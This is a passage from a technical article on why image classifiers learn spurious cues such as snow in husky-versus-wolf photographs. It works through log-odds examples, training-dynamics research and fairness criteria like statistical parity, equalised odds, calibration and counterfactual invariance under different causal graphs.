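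The datasets also differ in the type of image and the disease, so comparing them can't prove that the visibility of the group caused the difference in results. But the pattern matches the formula's prediction. Snow is at the visible end of this scale because a patch of white pixels is very easy to detect in a photograph.

### A worked example with snow

We can use a small numerical example to calculate how much a classifier would gain from the snow. Like the picture editor's dataset, it has equal numbers of wolves and huskies, with snow in 95 per cent of the wolf photographs and 5 per cent of the husky photographs. The classifier also has V, which is everything the pixels show of the animal's body. Because of distance, blur and awkward poses, V indicates the right species only 90 per cent of the time.

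The features X are therefore a pair, the background S and the view V. Given the species, they are independent: a wolf in snow is no easier or harder to recognise by its body than a wolf on grass. The probability of any photograph is then a product of three terms:

P(Y, S, V) = P(Y) × P(S | Y) × P(V | Y)

The probability that a photograph shows a wolf in snow with a body that looks like a wolf's is 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.4275, which is 855 photographs in a collection of 2,000. The other numbers are calculated the same way.

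| What the photograph shows | Wolves | Huskies |
|---|---|---|
| Snow, and an animal that looks like a wolf | 855 | 5 |
| Snow, and an animal that looks like a husky | 95 | 45 |
| No snow, and an animal that looks like a wolf | 45 | 95 |
| No snow, and an animal that looks like a husky | 5 | 855 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The example assumes that the labels are correct and that there is no presentation disparity. Real snow could create such a disparity, for instance by covering the animals' legs, which would make V less reliable in snow than elsewhere. Because the example keeps snow separate from the quality of the view, the frequency of snow can change while the view stays equally good. If half the pictures of each species had snow, each 95 and 5 in the table would become 50, and each 855 and 45 would become 450.

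## Why would a classifier use the snow when the animal is in view?

The view of the animal may leave some doubt about the species. Even a perfect learning method would then use the snow, because it improves the guess on photographs like those in the training set. But classifiers also come to rely on such cues when the animal alone would give the right answer every time. A perfect learning method would not need the snow in that case, so the cause must lie in how training works. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, sort earlier explanations in much the same way.

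### When the snow is the best bet

In the worked example, the snow matches the species in 95 per cent of the photographs and the view of the animal in 90 per cent. We can compare the two clues by their log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The two species are equally common, and the clues are independent given the species, so their log-odds simply add up:

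ln [P(wolf | S, V) / P(husky | S, V)] = ± ln(0.95/0.05) ± ln(0.9/0.1) = ± ln 19 ± ln 9

The first term adds ln 19, or about 2.9, if there is snow and subtracts it if there isn't. The second adds ln 9, or about 2.2, if the animal looks like a wolf and subtracts it if the animal looks like a husky. A positive total means that a wolf is more likely. If there is snow but the animal looks like a husky, the total is ln 19 − ln 9, or about 0.75, so a wolf is more likely. This matches the counts, since 95 of the 140 photographs with snow and a husky-like animal show wolves.

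The most accurate rule for this collection therefore follows the snow, whatever the animal looks like. Its advantage disappears when the frequency of snow changes:

| Share of wolves / huskies in snow | Accuracy of following the snow | Accuracy of following the animal |
|---|---|---|
| 95% / 5% (training) | 95% | 90% |
| 50% / 50% (no link) | 50% | 90% |
| 5% / 95% (link reversed) | 5% | 90% |

Once the animal cue is right more than 95 per cent of the time, the best rule follows the animal whenever the two cues disagree. At 97 per cent, the animal cue contributes ln(97/3), about 3.5, to the log-odds. The snow still affects the probabilities unless the animal cue is never wrong. At 97 per cent, an animal that looks like a husky has a 37 per cent chance of being a wolf if there is snow and a 0.2 per cent chance if there is none.

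The view of the animal can also be 90 per cent reliable on average but vary widely between photographs. Suppose it is 99 per cent reliable in the clearest four-fifths of the photographs and 54 per cent reliable in the rest, while snow is equally informative in both. The best rule then uses the animal in the clear photographs and the snow in the blurred ones. It gets 98 per cent right in training and 80 per cent when the link between snow and animal is reversed. This classifier would look sound on most photographs because it relies on snow only in the blurred ones.

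*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that in regression, where the target is a number, there is a trade-off between a model's reliance on a spurious cue and its error on new data of the same kind. Relying on the cue can therefore improve the test score.

### Noise alone can bring in group membership

The same thing happens when S is a trait of a person. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, study a predictor that receives a noisy measurement of the fair attributes, X = X* + noise, together with the person's group. They assume unlimited data, correct targets, the same noise for everybody, and a target that depends only on X*. Even under these favourable conditions, the predictor can give weight to the group.

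In their example, the target equals X*. Group 0 is twice as large as group 1. X* has an average of 1 and a variance of 0.5 in group 0, and an average of 4 and a variance of 1 in group 1. The noise has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The linear predictor with the smallest squared error is

Ŷ = 0.4 X + 1.8 S + 0.6

The prediction is 0.4 times the person's measurement plus 0.6 times their group's average. Because the measurement is unreliable, the predictor moves each estimate towards the group's average. For people whose true value is 3, the predictions average 1.8 in group 0 and 3.6 in group 1.

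The weight on S comes from the formula

noise variance / (noise variance + average variance within groups) × difference between the groups' averages

which here is 1/(1 + 2/3) × 3 = 1.8. Without noise it would be zero. The number of examples does not appear in the formula, so collecting more data of the same quality would not help.

Without S as an input, the best predictor is (8/11) X + 6/11. It gives people with the same measurement the same prediction, but on average it underestimates group 1 by 0.55 and overestimates group 0 by 0.27.

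Khani and Liang also added noise to three real datasets on crime rates in US communities, law students' grades and secondary-school pupils' grades. In the datasets where the groups had different averages, the weight on group membership rose with the noise. They also show that a predictor trained with S remains biased for some time after the groups become alike. If a developer combines one old batch of data with K new batches of the same size, the difference shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/(K + 1).

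### The preference for simple features

In many tasks, the picture does determine the answer. If the task is to tell whether a person's hair is blond, the colour of the hair is enough, and the rest of the photograph adds no information. The most accurate rule would ignore S, but trained networks often use it.

One explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested it with images made of two pictures. Each image in the first class had a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, and each image in the second had a 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks all reached 100 per cent accuracy. Randomly swapping the vehicles left their predictions unchanged, while randomly swapping the digits made the predictions random. A network trained on the vehicles alone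 got 95.4 per cent right, so the four networks had ignored a very informative half of each image.

In that experiment, the networks could classify perfectly from the digits alone, so using the vehicles could not improve their accuracy. In a second experiment, the simple feature was less accurate than the complex ones. Each example was a list of 50 numbers. A single threshold on one number gave the right class 95 per cent of the time. Each of the other numbers determined the class completely, but the classes alternated across seven bands of its values, so a rule using it needed six thresholds. Small networks trained without the simple feature reached 100 per cent accuracy. Networks trained with it scored about 95 per cent on new examples and fell to 50 per cent when the researchers shuffled that feature, which shows that they had learned the simpler rule even though it was five points less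 accurate.

Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that spurious features in real data are simple in this sense. The hypothesis is plausible for snow, which is easy to detect.

More recent work suggests that the preference depends on the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare a network to somebody who has to record the labels of N examples in as few bits as possible. The cost of using a rule is

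bits to describe the rule + N × extra bits per label

where the extra bits pay for the rule's uncertainty and errors. Snow that matches the species 95 per cent of the time costs about 0.29 bits per photograph, and a perfect animal rule costs none. If the animal rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe, it becomes the cheaper choice after about 3,500 photographs. With snow that matches only 90 per cent of the time, it takes about 2,100. In Ribeiro and colleagues' training set, where the match was perfect, the snow rule would have remained cheaper however many such photographs they had added.

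To test the theory, Marty and colleagues trained networks to tell low handwritten digits from high ones. The digit's colour and a small watermark at the edge of the picture were also correlated with the answer. They trained on datasets of different sizes, then shuffled one feature at a time to see how much accuracy fell. As the datasets grew, the networks went from relying on colour to relying on the digit's shape. The dataset sizes at which networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976 with the sizes the theory predicted.

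But more data did not always make the networks more robust. In another series, the watermark was harder to learn than the shape, but the networks eventually switched to it for the first reason, that it was the better predictor on the training data.

These results qualify the earlier finding. Shah and colleagues' networks had enough examples to learn the complicated features in isolation, but perhaps not enough to switch to them from simpler ones. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a way to find networks that do use the vehicles in the pictures of digits and vehicles, by treating the top ranks in a spectral analysis as the most important features. The original networks' failure to use the vehicles was therefore not inevitable.

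### Large models can memorise the exceptions

An overparameterised model is larger than it needs to be to fit every training example. It can reach zero training error with almost any rule, because it can use details peculiar to each picture to memorise the cases that the rule gets wrong. In the snow example, a model that follows the snow has 100 photographs to memorise, and one that follows the animal has 200. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) argue in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that large models tend towards the solution with the fewest examples to memorise, and prove that this can make a linear model use a cue like the snow.

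They trained networks of different widths to recognise blond hair in a dataset of celebrity photographs where few of the blond people are men. They gave each of the four combinations of hair colour and sex the same total weight in training, so that ignoring the rare ones would noticeably raise a small model's training loss. They measured worst-group error, the error rate in the combination where the model does worst. Worst-group accuracy is 100 per cent minus this figure.

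The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 12.4 per cent in training and 25.6 per cent on new photographs. Wide networks made no training errors, but their worst-group error on new photographs was over 60 per cent, even though their average error was lower. Giving extra weight to the rare combinations made little difference to these networks because they already fitted every example. In a second dataset, which showed birds against land or water, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6 per cent for a small model and 42.4 per cent for models large enough to fit all the training examples.

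Sagawa and colleagues then reproduced the pattern with 3,000 artificial examples, 90 per cent of which had a cue that matched the label. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5 per cent, while the error of very large models levelled off at about 55 per cent. When the cue matched the label in only half the examples, large models did better than small ones, so size did harm only when the dataset was biased.

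However, counting memorised examples can't explain every case in which a classifier uses the snow. If the view of the animal were perfect, a classifier that followed the animal would have nothing to memorise, while one that followed the snow would still have to memorise 100 photographs.

### What cross-entropy rewards

Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, a loss that depends on the classifier's confidence as well as its answer. If the label y is +1 or −1 and the classifier gives the example a score f(x), the loss is

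ln(1 + exp(−y × f(x)))

The margin, y × f(x), is positive when the answer is right. The loss falls as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Gradient descent repeatedly changes the coefficients in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, so it keeps changing them even after all the answers are right. If a linear classifier can separate the two classes, gradient descent tends towards the max-margin solution, which is the set of coefficients with the smallest sum of squares that gives every example a margin of at least 1.

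Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, show that a classifier can favour a cue over a perfect feature. Each of their examples was a list of 300 numbers. The first was the cue, either +10 or −10, and its sign matched the label 90 per cent of the time. The second was the label itself, and the other 298 were random noise. A linear classifier could have got every example right by using only the second number. After training on 1,000 examples, it got all of them right, but fewer than 40 per cent right on a test set where the cue matched the label only 10 per cent of the time. Training for 50,000 passes through the data did not help. The classifier had fewer coefficients than training examples, so overparameterisation does not explain the failure.

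The classifier relied on the cue because the cue was larger. A coefficient of 0.1 on the cue gives a margin of 1 wherever the cue matches the label, while the second number needs a coefficient of 1. The classifier fitted the training examples where the cue did not match the label with combinations of the noise, which did not work on new examples. On the test set, it was right about 90 per cent of the time where the cue matched the label and about 30 per cent of the time where it did not. When Puli and colleagues changed the loss so that it no longer rewarded ever larger margins, test accuracy was almost perfect on the same data, which is good evidence for their explanation.

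The result depends on the cue being numerically large. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) gives some support for this assumption, using a dataset of red and green handwritten digits in which colour matched the label 90 per cent of the time. Colour accounted for 25 per cent of the variance in the raw data, and networks readily learned the highest-variance features early in training. Snow can fill half a photograph with white, so it may have a similar advantage.

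Even a small cue can influence the classifier, though. Nagarajan and colleagues consider a dataset in which the max-margin solution gives the cue no weight. At the start of training, every example has about the same loss, so the first step raises the cue's coefficient in proportion to the share of examples where the cue matches the label minus the share where it does not. If snow matches the label 95 per cent of the time, this difference is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, compared with 1 for a perfect feature of the same size. Later steps could undo this, but they become smaller as the loss falls. The cue's relative influence declines roughly as 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it.

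One experiment isolated this effect using two datasets. In the first, a cue matched the label in exactly half the pictures. The second added copies of the matching pictures until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Both datasets contained the same distinct pictures, so the second gave a network nothing new to memorise, but networks trained on it were still more vulnerable to changes in the cue.

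### How rare the exceptions are

Much of the older theory concerns linear models or simplified forms of training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a two-layer neural network trained by ordinary gradient descent on small random batches. The label depends on whether two of the input numbers are equal, so neither is informative on its own. A third number, the cue, matches the label in all but a share λ of the examples.

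They prove that the network learns the cue first, and exponentially fast. The margins on examples that fit the cue then become large, so these examples contribute very little to further corrections, and the network almost stops learning the real rule. If λ shrinks quickly enough as the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100 per cent where the cue matches the label and 0 per cent where it does not. This happens even with data that would be enough to learn the real rule if the cue were absent. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) reports the same order of learning and proves it for the early stages of training in a different model.

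The proof does not cover cases where exceptions make up a fixed share of the examples. In simulations with 100 inputs, LaBonte and Muthukumar found that if exceptions were common enough, the network could still learn the real rule, starting around the 500th step. It also kept the cue, with some neurons responding mainly to the cue and others mainly to the real feature. This fits Marty and colleagues' finding that a network's reliance on the simple cue can be temporary, but a network that has learned the right rule can still be influenced by the wrong one.

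For an idealised network with a single neuron, they calculate how fast the real feature grows once the network has learned the cue:

growth rate = 2λ(1 − λ) × ln((1 − λ)/λ)

With 5 per cent exceptions, as in the snow example, the logarithm is again ln 19 and the rate is 0.28. With 1 per cent exceptions, the rate is 0.09, so the real feature takes roughly three times as long to catch up. A developer who stops training early may therefore get a classifier that relies on the snow, even if the same network would have learned to recognise the animals with more training.

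## What must a prediction be independent of to count as fair?

A classifier can reach a low training error by relying on snow, so preventing this requires a separate condition. Researchers usually write such conditions as independences between the prediction Ŷ, the nuisance variable S and the label Y. Most of these conditions come from work on fairness between groups of people.

### Three criteria

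Statistical parity requires Ŷ ⟂ S. The classifier must answer "wolf" equally often in photographs with snow and in photographs without it.

Equalised odds requires Ŷ ⟂ S | Y. Among wolves, the classifier must predict "wolf" equally often with and without snow, and the same must hold among huskies.

Calibration requires Y ⟂ S | Ŷ. Among the photographs that the classifier labels as wolves, the share that really show wolves must be the same with and without snow. Among those it labels as huskies, the share that really show huskies must also be the same. If the prediction is a probability, this must hold at every value. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also uses more abstract names for the criteria: independence, separation and sufficiency.

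A developer can check parity without knowing any of the right answers. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) say in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that many legal and professional frameworks rely on parity for this reason. An early version is the four-fifths rule, which del Barrio and colleagues trace to a Californian employment commission in 1971. It requires the lower of two groups' success rates to be at least 80 per cent of the higher. Equalised odds and calibration, by contrast, both need correct labels.

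In the worked example, 950 of the 1,000 photographs with snow show wolves, as do 50 of the 1,000 without snow. The table applies the criteria to two rules, one that predicts "wolf" when the animal looks like a wolf and one that predicts "wolf" when there is snow.

| Share (with snow / without snow) | Following the animal | Following the snow |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs called "wolf" | 86% / 14% | 100% / 0% |
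| Wolves called "wolf" | 90% / 90% | 100% / 0% |
| Huskies called "wolf" | 10% / 10% | 100% / 0% |
| Photographs called "wolf" that show wolves | 99% / 32% | 95% / no such photographs |

The animal rule meets equalised odds but fails parity and calibration. The snow rule fails parity and equalised odds as badly as possible. It meets calibration only trivially, because it never gives the same answer with and without snow.

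Calibration is a weak test for shortcuts because an estimate can be calibrated and still make full use of the background. The best possible estimate of the probability that a photograph shows a wolf uses everything in the picture, including the snow. Among photographs where this estimate is 70 per cent, 70 per cent show wolves, and this holds both for those with snow and for those without.

### Why no classifier can meet them all

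Suppose a classifier meets equalised odds. It calls a share t of the wolves "wolf" and a share u of the huskies, and both shares are the same with and without snow. Del Barrio and colleagues derive the gap in how often it answers "wolf" in the two kinds of photograph:

gap = (t − u) × [P(wolf | snow) − P(wolf | no snow)]

For the animal rule, the gap is (0.9 − 0.1) × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.72, the difference between 86 and 14 per cent. Parity requires a gap of zero, so either wolves must make up the same share of both kinds of photograph, or t must equal u, in which case the classifier can't tell wolves from huskies.

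Bargh and colleagues give an invented example of a useless classifier that meets both criteria. A bank receives 6,000 mortgage applications from experienced workers, a third of whom would repay on time, and 2,000 from young workers, a tenth of whom would. The classifier selects 30 per cent of the good borrowers and 30 per cent of the bad ones in each group, so it does no better than drawing lots.

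The argument depends on there being two labels, because with three, differences between the labels can cancel out. For example, the photographs with snow might all show wolfdogs, while the others are half huskies and half wolves. A classifier that answers "wolf" for no huskies, half the wolfdogs and all the wolves gives that answer for 50 per cent of the photographs with snow and 50 per cent of those without, so it meets parity. It also meets equalised odds, because each kind of animal appears only with snow or only without it.

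Equalised odds conflicts with calibration because of Bayes' rule. The odds that an animal called "wolf" really is one are the starting odds multiplied by t/u, where t is the share of wolves called "wolf" and u is the share of huskies called "wolf". With snow, the starting odds are 19 to 1 and t/u is 9, so the final odds are 171 to 1. Without snow, the starting odds are 1 to 19, so the final odds are 9 to 19, or about 1 to 2. If t/u is the same in both groups and the starting odds differ, the final odds must differ too, unless the classifier makes no mistakes.

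Parity and calibration conflict even more directly. If the predictions have the same distribution in both groups, and the labels for each prediction do too, then the labels must have the same distribution in both groups overall. Del Barrio and colleagues point out that parity can coexist with a weaker form of calibration, which applies only to positive predictions. But to satisfy both, the classifier in the snow example would have to detect 19 times as large a share of the wolves without snow as of the wolves in snow, so it would miss at least 18 of every 19 wolves in snow.

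The conflict became well known through COMPAS, a program used in American courts to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Bargh and colleagues recount that its design satisfied the weaker form of calibration, while a later study found that it violated equalised odds. The program wrongly rated African American defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants, and wrongly rated white defendants as low-risk more often. Which criterion should have come first can't be settled mathematically, but a causal model might settle it because it describes how S became associated with the label.

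### The conditions for distorted features

For the model in which S distorts the features, del Barrio and colleagues require two things of the fair attributes X*:

X* ⟂ S | Y and Y ⟂ S | X*

Among animals of one species, the bodily traits are unrelated to the snow. And for somebody who knows the traits, the snow adds nothing about the species. Each condition sounds reasonable, but together they are very restrictive. For any traits x and species y that can occur together, they imply

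P(S | Y = y) = P(S | X* = x, Y = y) = P(S | X* = x)

If some set of traits could belong to either a wolf or a husky, then snow must be as common behind animals with those traits as it is behind wolves, and also as common as it is behind huskies. So snow is equally common behind wolves and huskies. If every combination of values is possible, the two conditions together imply that S is independent of Y.

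Yet del Barrio and colleagues also state that Y is not independent of S. With two labels, all of this can be true only if X* determines the label. With more labels, X* may leave some uncertainty, but only between labels with the same frequency of snow. For example, X* might not determine whether a dog is a husky or a malamute, provided people photograph both equally often in snow.

This is plausible for animals, since a complete description of the body determines the species. It is much less plausible for loans, because a borrower's income and spending never fully determine whether they will repay. So if repayment is correlated with S, at least one of the conditions must fail.

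In the worked example, the view of the animal, V, gives incomplete information about the species. V is independent of the snow within each species, so it meets the condition on the left. It fails the other condition because an animal that looks like a husky is far more likely to be a wolf if there is snow.

### Parity does not fit this model

Del Barrio and colleagues pair distorted features with statistical parity. Their own conditions point to equalised odds. If X* is unrelated to S among cases with the same label, so is anything calculated from X*:

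P(g(X*) | S, Y) = P(g(X*) | Y)

for any function g. The same goes for a function of V, because the blur and awkward poses that separate V from X* have nothing to do with the snow. Every such prediction meets equalised odds. By the formula for the gap, it also fails parity whenever S and Y are correlated, unless it is useless. The animal rule does exactly this, although it never looks at the background.

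We can also work out how accurate a rule can be if it meets parity. One of the best such rules labels half of the photographs with snow and half of those without snow "wolf". In snow, it labels 500 of the 860 animals that look like wolves "wolf", and all the rest "husky". Without snow, it labels all 140 animals that look like wolves "wolf", along with 360 of the 860 that look like huskies. It gets about 1,088 of the 2,000 photographs right, or 54 per cent. 
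Labelling a different share of the photographs "wolf" can't improve on this.

This rule satisfies parity but still depends heavily on the nuisance variable, snow, only in the opposite direction. It gives different answers for animals that look the same, to cancel the difference in how common the species are. In a collection where half of each species stood in snow, it would be right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the animal rule.

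Equalised odds restricts this much more. To satisfy it, a rule based on the snow and the view of the animal must give animals that look alike the same chance of being called "wolf", whatever the background. The most accurate such rule uses the animal's appearance and is right 90 per cent of the time.

If snow were unrelated to species, the animal rule would satisfy parity because it would predict "wolf" for half of the photographs with snow and half of those without. Del Barrio and colleagues' pairing works for such a collection, but snow would not help predict the species there.

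### Changing only the snow

The criteria so far compare groups of photographs. One can also ask about a single photograph: would the prediction change if the snow were different and everything else stayed the same? Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn this into a definition. Let X(s) be the features that a case would have had if S had been s. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant if

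f(X(s)) = f(X(s′))

for all values s and s′, except perhaps in cases with probability zero. The animal rule is invariant. The snow rule would change its answer on every photograph.

When S is a protected attribute, the same requirement is called counterfactual fairness. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, evaluate it using a causal model. They infer a person's unobserved background variables from what is known about the person, replace the value of S in the model, and compute what the features and the prediction would then have been.

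Their example of a car insurer has the same graph as the distorted-features model. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. People of one race also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. X is the preference for red, X* is aggressiveness and S is race. Suppose that X = X* + 2S. A driver with S = 1 and X = 5 has an aggressiveness of 3. If S had been 0, the same driver would have had X = 3, and an insurer that looks only at X would have charged them less. An insurer that uses X − 2S gets 3 in both cases.

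So adding S to the calculation can make an unfair prediction fair. Kusner and colleagues show that in a linear model of this kind, ordinary regression on both X and S recovers aggressiveness by itself, because aggressiveness is unrelated to race. In Khani and Liang's examples, where the groups' averages differed, the weight on S did more than correct the measurement.

The surest way to make a prediction invariant to S is to use only variables that S does not affect. This is true regardless of what it would mean to change a person's race and nothing else.

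### The direction of causation decides

Invariance can't be checked directly from ordinary data, because nobody sees the same animal at the same moment with and without snow, but it has consequences that can be checked. Veitch and colleagues identify the part of the features that S does not affect, which is V in the worked example. An invariant prediction depends only on V, so the paths between V and S determine which criterion it meets. Their theorem covers three cases.

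If the label Y causes the features, every path from V to S runs through Y. For example, if Y and S have a common cause C, the graph is V ← Y ← C → S. Knowing Y blocks the path, so an invariant prediction must be independent of S given Y, a condition called equalised odds. The same is true if the association between Y and S comes from selection.

If the features cause the label and a common cause C links S to Y, the graph is V → Y ← C → S. Y is a common effect of V and C, which blocks the path between V and S. V is therefore independent of S, so an invariant prediction must also be independent of S, as parity requires.

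If the features cause the label and selection links S to Y, the graph is V → Y → T ← S, and the dataset contains only cases with T = 1. This selection opens the path between V and S at T. Conditioning on the label Y closes it, so the criterion is equalised odds. This case also requires the assumption that the association is "purely spurious", meaning that the other features add nothing about the label once V and S are known. Without this assumption, S could also influence the label through those features, and conditioning on Y would open that path.

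Veitch and colleagues illustrate features that cause the label with a program that predicts from the text of a product review whether readers will vote it helpful. The tone of the review should not affect the prediction. But book buyers might write more positive reviews and also vote more generously, which would make product type a common cause of tone and votes. The numbers below are invented and use thoroughness as V.

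| Reviews that readers vote helpful | Thorough | Brief |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 90 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Negative | 50 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

A program that predicts "helpful" for thorough reviews, whatever their tone, gives that answer for half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, so it satisfies parity. But it fails equalised odds, because it identifies 64 per cent (90 of 140) of the positive reviews that readers found helpful and 83 per cent (50 of 60) of the negative ones. In the wolf example, the program satisfied equalised odds but failed parity. The two examples differ only in the direction of the arrow between V and Y.

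An animal's species determines how it looks, so the fairness criterion in the husky and wolf example is equalised odds. This holds whether snow became associated with wolves through the region, the picture editor or owners who photograph huskies indoors, because in each case the path from the snow to the animal's appearance runs through its species.

Even a classifier that ignores the background may fail equalised odds when the background and the animal's body share a cause other than the species. For example, if huskies grow thicker coats in winter, the season affects both the snow and the coat. Enforcing equalised odds would then discard more information than necessary. Veitch and colleagues name this kind of common cause as the main limitation of their work.

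### What invariance guarantees elsewhere

Veitch and colleagues also connect invariance to distribution shift. They consider settings where the causal relationships and the frequency of each label stay the same, but the common cause or the selection rule changes. When the label causes the features, the invariant classifier with the lowest average loss in training is also the best invariant classifier in every such setting, so a developer can find it without data from the new setting. When the features cause the label, this result requires further assumptions.

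In the training collection, the snow rule is more accurate than the animal rule, so the best invariant classifier need not be the best classifier overall. But a developer who doesn't know how the association will change may care most about the worst case. Veitch and colleagues prove that if the association is purely spurious and no value of S rules out a label, the best invariant classifier is also the best in the worst case. This is because any gain from using the snow becomes a loss when the correlation reverses.

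Without that assumption, invariance can be too strict. In their counterexample, a feature is present only when both Y and S equal 1. Wolf tracks would be such a feature if they were visible only in snow. Tracks would be proof of a wolf in any collection of photos, but an invariant classifier would have to ignore them because removing the snow would remove them too.

### Wrong labels and selected applicants

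In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) extend the method to calibration and wrong labels. They assume that nothing in the model causes the protected attribute and that its association with the label is purely spurious. Under these assumptions, three situations lead to three different fairness criteria.

The label may be wrong in a way that depends on S. A program that predicts reoffending learns from crimes that somebody reported and prosecuted. If the police treat races differently, race affects the record even if it does not affect the crime. The graph is V → Y* → Y ← S, where Y* is the actual crime, Y is the record and S is race. Y blocks the path between V and S, so a fair prediction meets parity.

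Selection into the data may depend on the label. For example, sick people and wealthy people may both be overrepresented in a set of laboratory tests, because both are more likely to be tested. A fair prediction then satisfies equalised odds (it is independent of wealth given whether the person is sick), as in the theorem of Veitch and colleagues.

Selection (T) may also depend on the features (V) that cause the label (Y). A bank has repayment data only for its own customers, who chose it partly because of their finances and partly for reasons related to S. The graph is Y ← V → T ← S. The path from Y to S runs through V, so once V is known, S adds no information about repayment. Anthis and Veitch pair this case with calibration.

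That last pairing holds if the prediction is the probability of repayment given V, but not if the bank turns that probability into a yes-or-no decision. Suppose the bank approves everyone whose chance of repaying is above 50 per cent. In the first group, 80 of the 100 people it approves have a 90 per cent chance and 20 have a 60 per cent chance. In the second group, 20 have a 90 per cent chance and 80 have a 60 per cent chance. On average, 84 per cent of the approved people in the first group will repay and 66 per cent in the second, although the bank treated people with the same V alike.

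Anthis and Veitch checked the pairings on an income dataset, adding a simulated protected attribute and each kind of bias in turn. To get a fair prediction, they calculated each person's prediction once for each value of S and took a weighted average. The table shows how much the groups still differed on each criterion.

| Bias added to the data | Parity | Equalised odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
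| Wrong labels | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.816 |
| Selection on the label | 0.132 | 0.002 | 0.223 |
| Selection on the features | 0.143 | 0.079 | 0.004 |

In every row, only the predicted criterion is close to zero. Because the researchers created both the attribute and the biases, this confirms the reasoning but doesn't show that real data follow these graphs.

They also prove that in the two cases of selection, the most accurate fair predictor on the biased data is also the most accurate of all predictors on data without the selection. For selection on the label, this holds only if each label is as common in the biased data as in the data without the selection. In the snow example, if half of each species stands in snow, no predictor is more accurate than one that relies on the animal itself. The guarantee does not cover wrong labels, because accuracy then depends on how the errors arose.

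### The model for distorted labels

Anthis and Veitch's result for wrong labels contradicts del Barrio and colleagues, who pair their model of distorted labels with equalised odds. The conditions in the review are

X ⟂ S | Y and Y* ⟂ S | Y

where Y* is the fair score. The hiring records show the difficulty. Half of each group deserved the job, but among the people the managers rejected, this was true of none of the 50 men and 20 of the 70 women. Given the recorded decision, the fair score still depends on sex, so the condition on Y* fails.

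A fair program would select 50 men and 50 women, which satisfies parity. It would fail equalised odds when measured against the records, because it would select 29 per cent of the rejected women and none of the rejected men. A program that copied the managers would pass, so the biased program would score higher on equalised odds, as it would in ordinary testing. Kusner and colleagues make a similar point about arrest records. If the police arrest more people in some neighbourhoods because they patrol them more, an error-rate criterion measured against arrests will not correct for the extra patrols.

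Del Barrio and colleagues add that equalised odds suits cases where the true outcome is available. The fair program would satisfy it when measured against Y*. But if Y* were recorded, a developer could train on it and avoid the distorted label. The conditions that Del Barrio and colleagues give also make sense for selection on the label, where S is connected to the features only through Y. This is the case where Anthis and Veitch also arrive at equalised odds.

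Parity assumes that the fair score is unrelated to S, so if 50 of the men and 30 of the women had deserved the job, a perfectly fair program would fail it. *How to be fair?* (2024) examines the case where the world satisfies parity but somebody then distorted the labels. It derives conditions that the resulting data must meet, and finds it improbable that one of its datasets arose in this way. Bargh and colleagues recommend comparing the groups' rates of positive labels before relying on parity, though distorted labels would make that comparison misleading too.

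### Passing the test is not enough

Anthis and Veitch state that, in each of their pairings, a prediction is counterfactually fair if and only if it meets the criterion. Concluding that a prediction is counterfactually fair because it meets the criterion requires faithfulness, the assumption that the only independences are those the graph implies and that no effects cancel exactly.

*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) proves that without such an assumption, no set of independences guarantees invariance, or even limits how often a prediction would change. A classifier can combine the snow with something irrelevant, such as the photograph's file number. Suppose it predicts "wolf" for even-numbered photographs with snow and odd-numbered photographs without snow, and "husky" for the rest. It satisfies parity and equalised odds because it calls half of the wolves and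 half of the huskies "wolf", with and without snow, but adding or removing the snow would reverse every prediction.

The problem also arises with less artificial predictors. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) responds to Rosenblatt and Witter's claim that the two are equivalent. One of Silva's counterexamples takes a person's score, subtracts their group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, the results have the same distribution in both groups, which satisfies demographic parity. They are counterfactually fair only if each person would have had the same relative position in the other group. No data can show whether that is true, because each person's score is known for only one group.

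Faithfulness is a reasonable assumption about nature, where effects would cancel exactly only by coincidence. It is harder to defend for a classifier trained to meet a criterion, because training may achieve this by making effects cancel. The rule that met parity in the snow example did so this way. If the graph is right, a prediction that fails the criterion is not invariant, but one that meets it may still not be invariant.

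For each graph, the table lists the criterion that a prediction based only on V meets. S may also affect other features. In graphs that include T, the dataset contains only cases with T = 1.

| Source of the association between S and Y | Graph | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| None | V ← Y or V → Y, with S separate | All three |
| Common cause, label causes features (wolves from two regions) | V ← Y ← C → S | Equalised odds |
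| Selection on the label, label causes features (the picture editor) | V ← Y → T ← S | Equalised odds |
| Common cause, features cause label (helpful reviews) | V → Y ← C → S | Parity |
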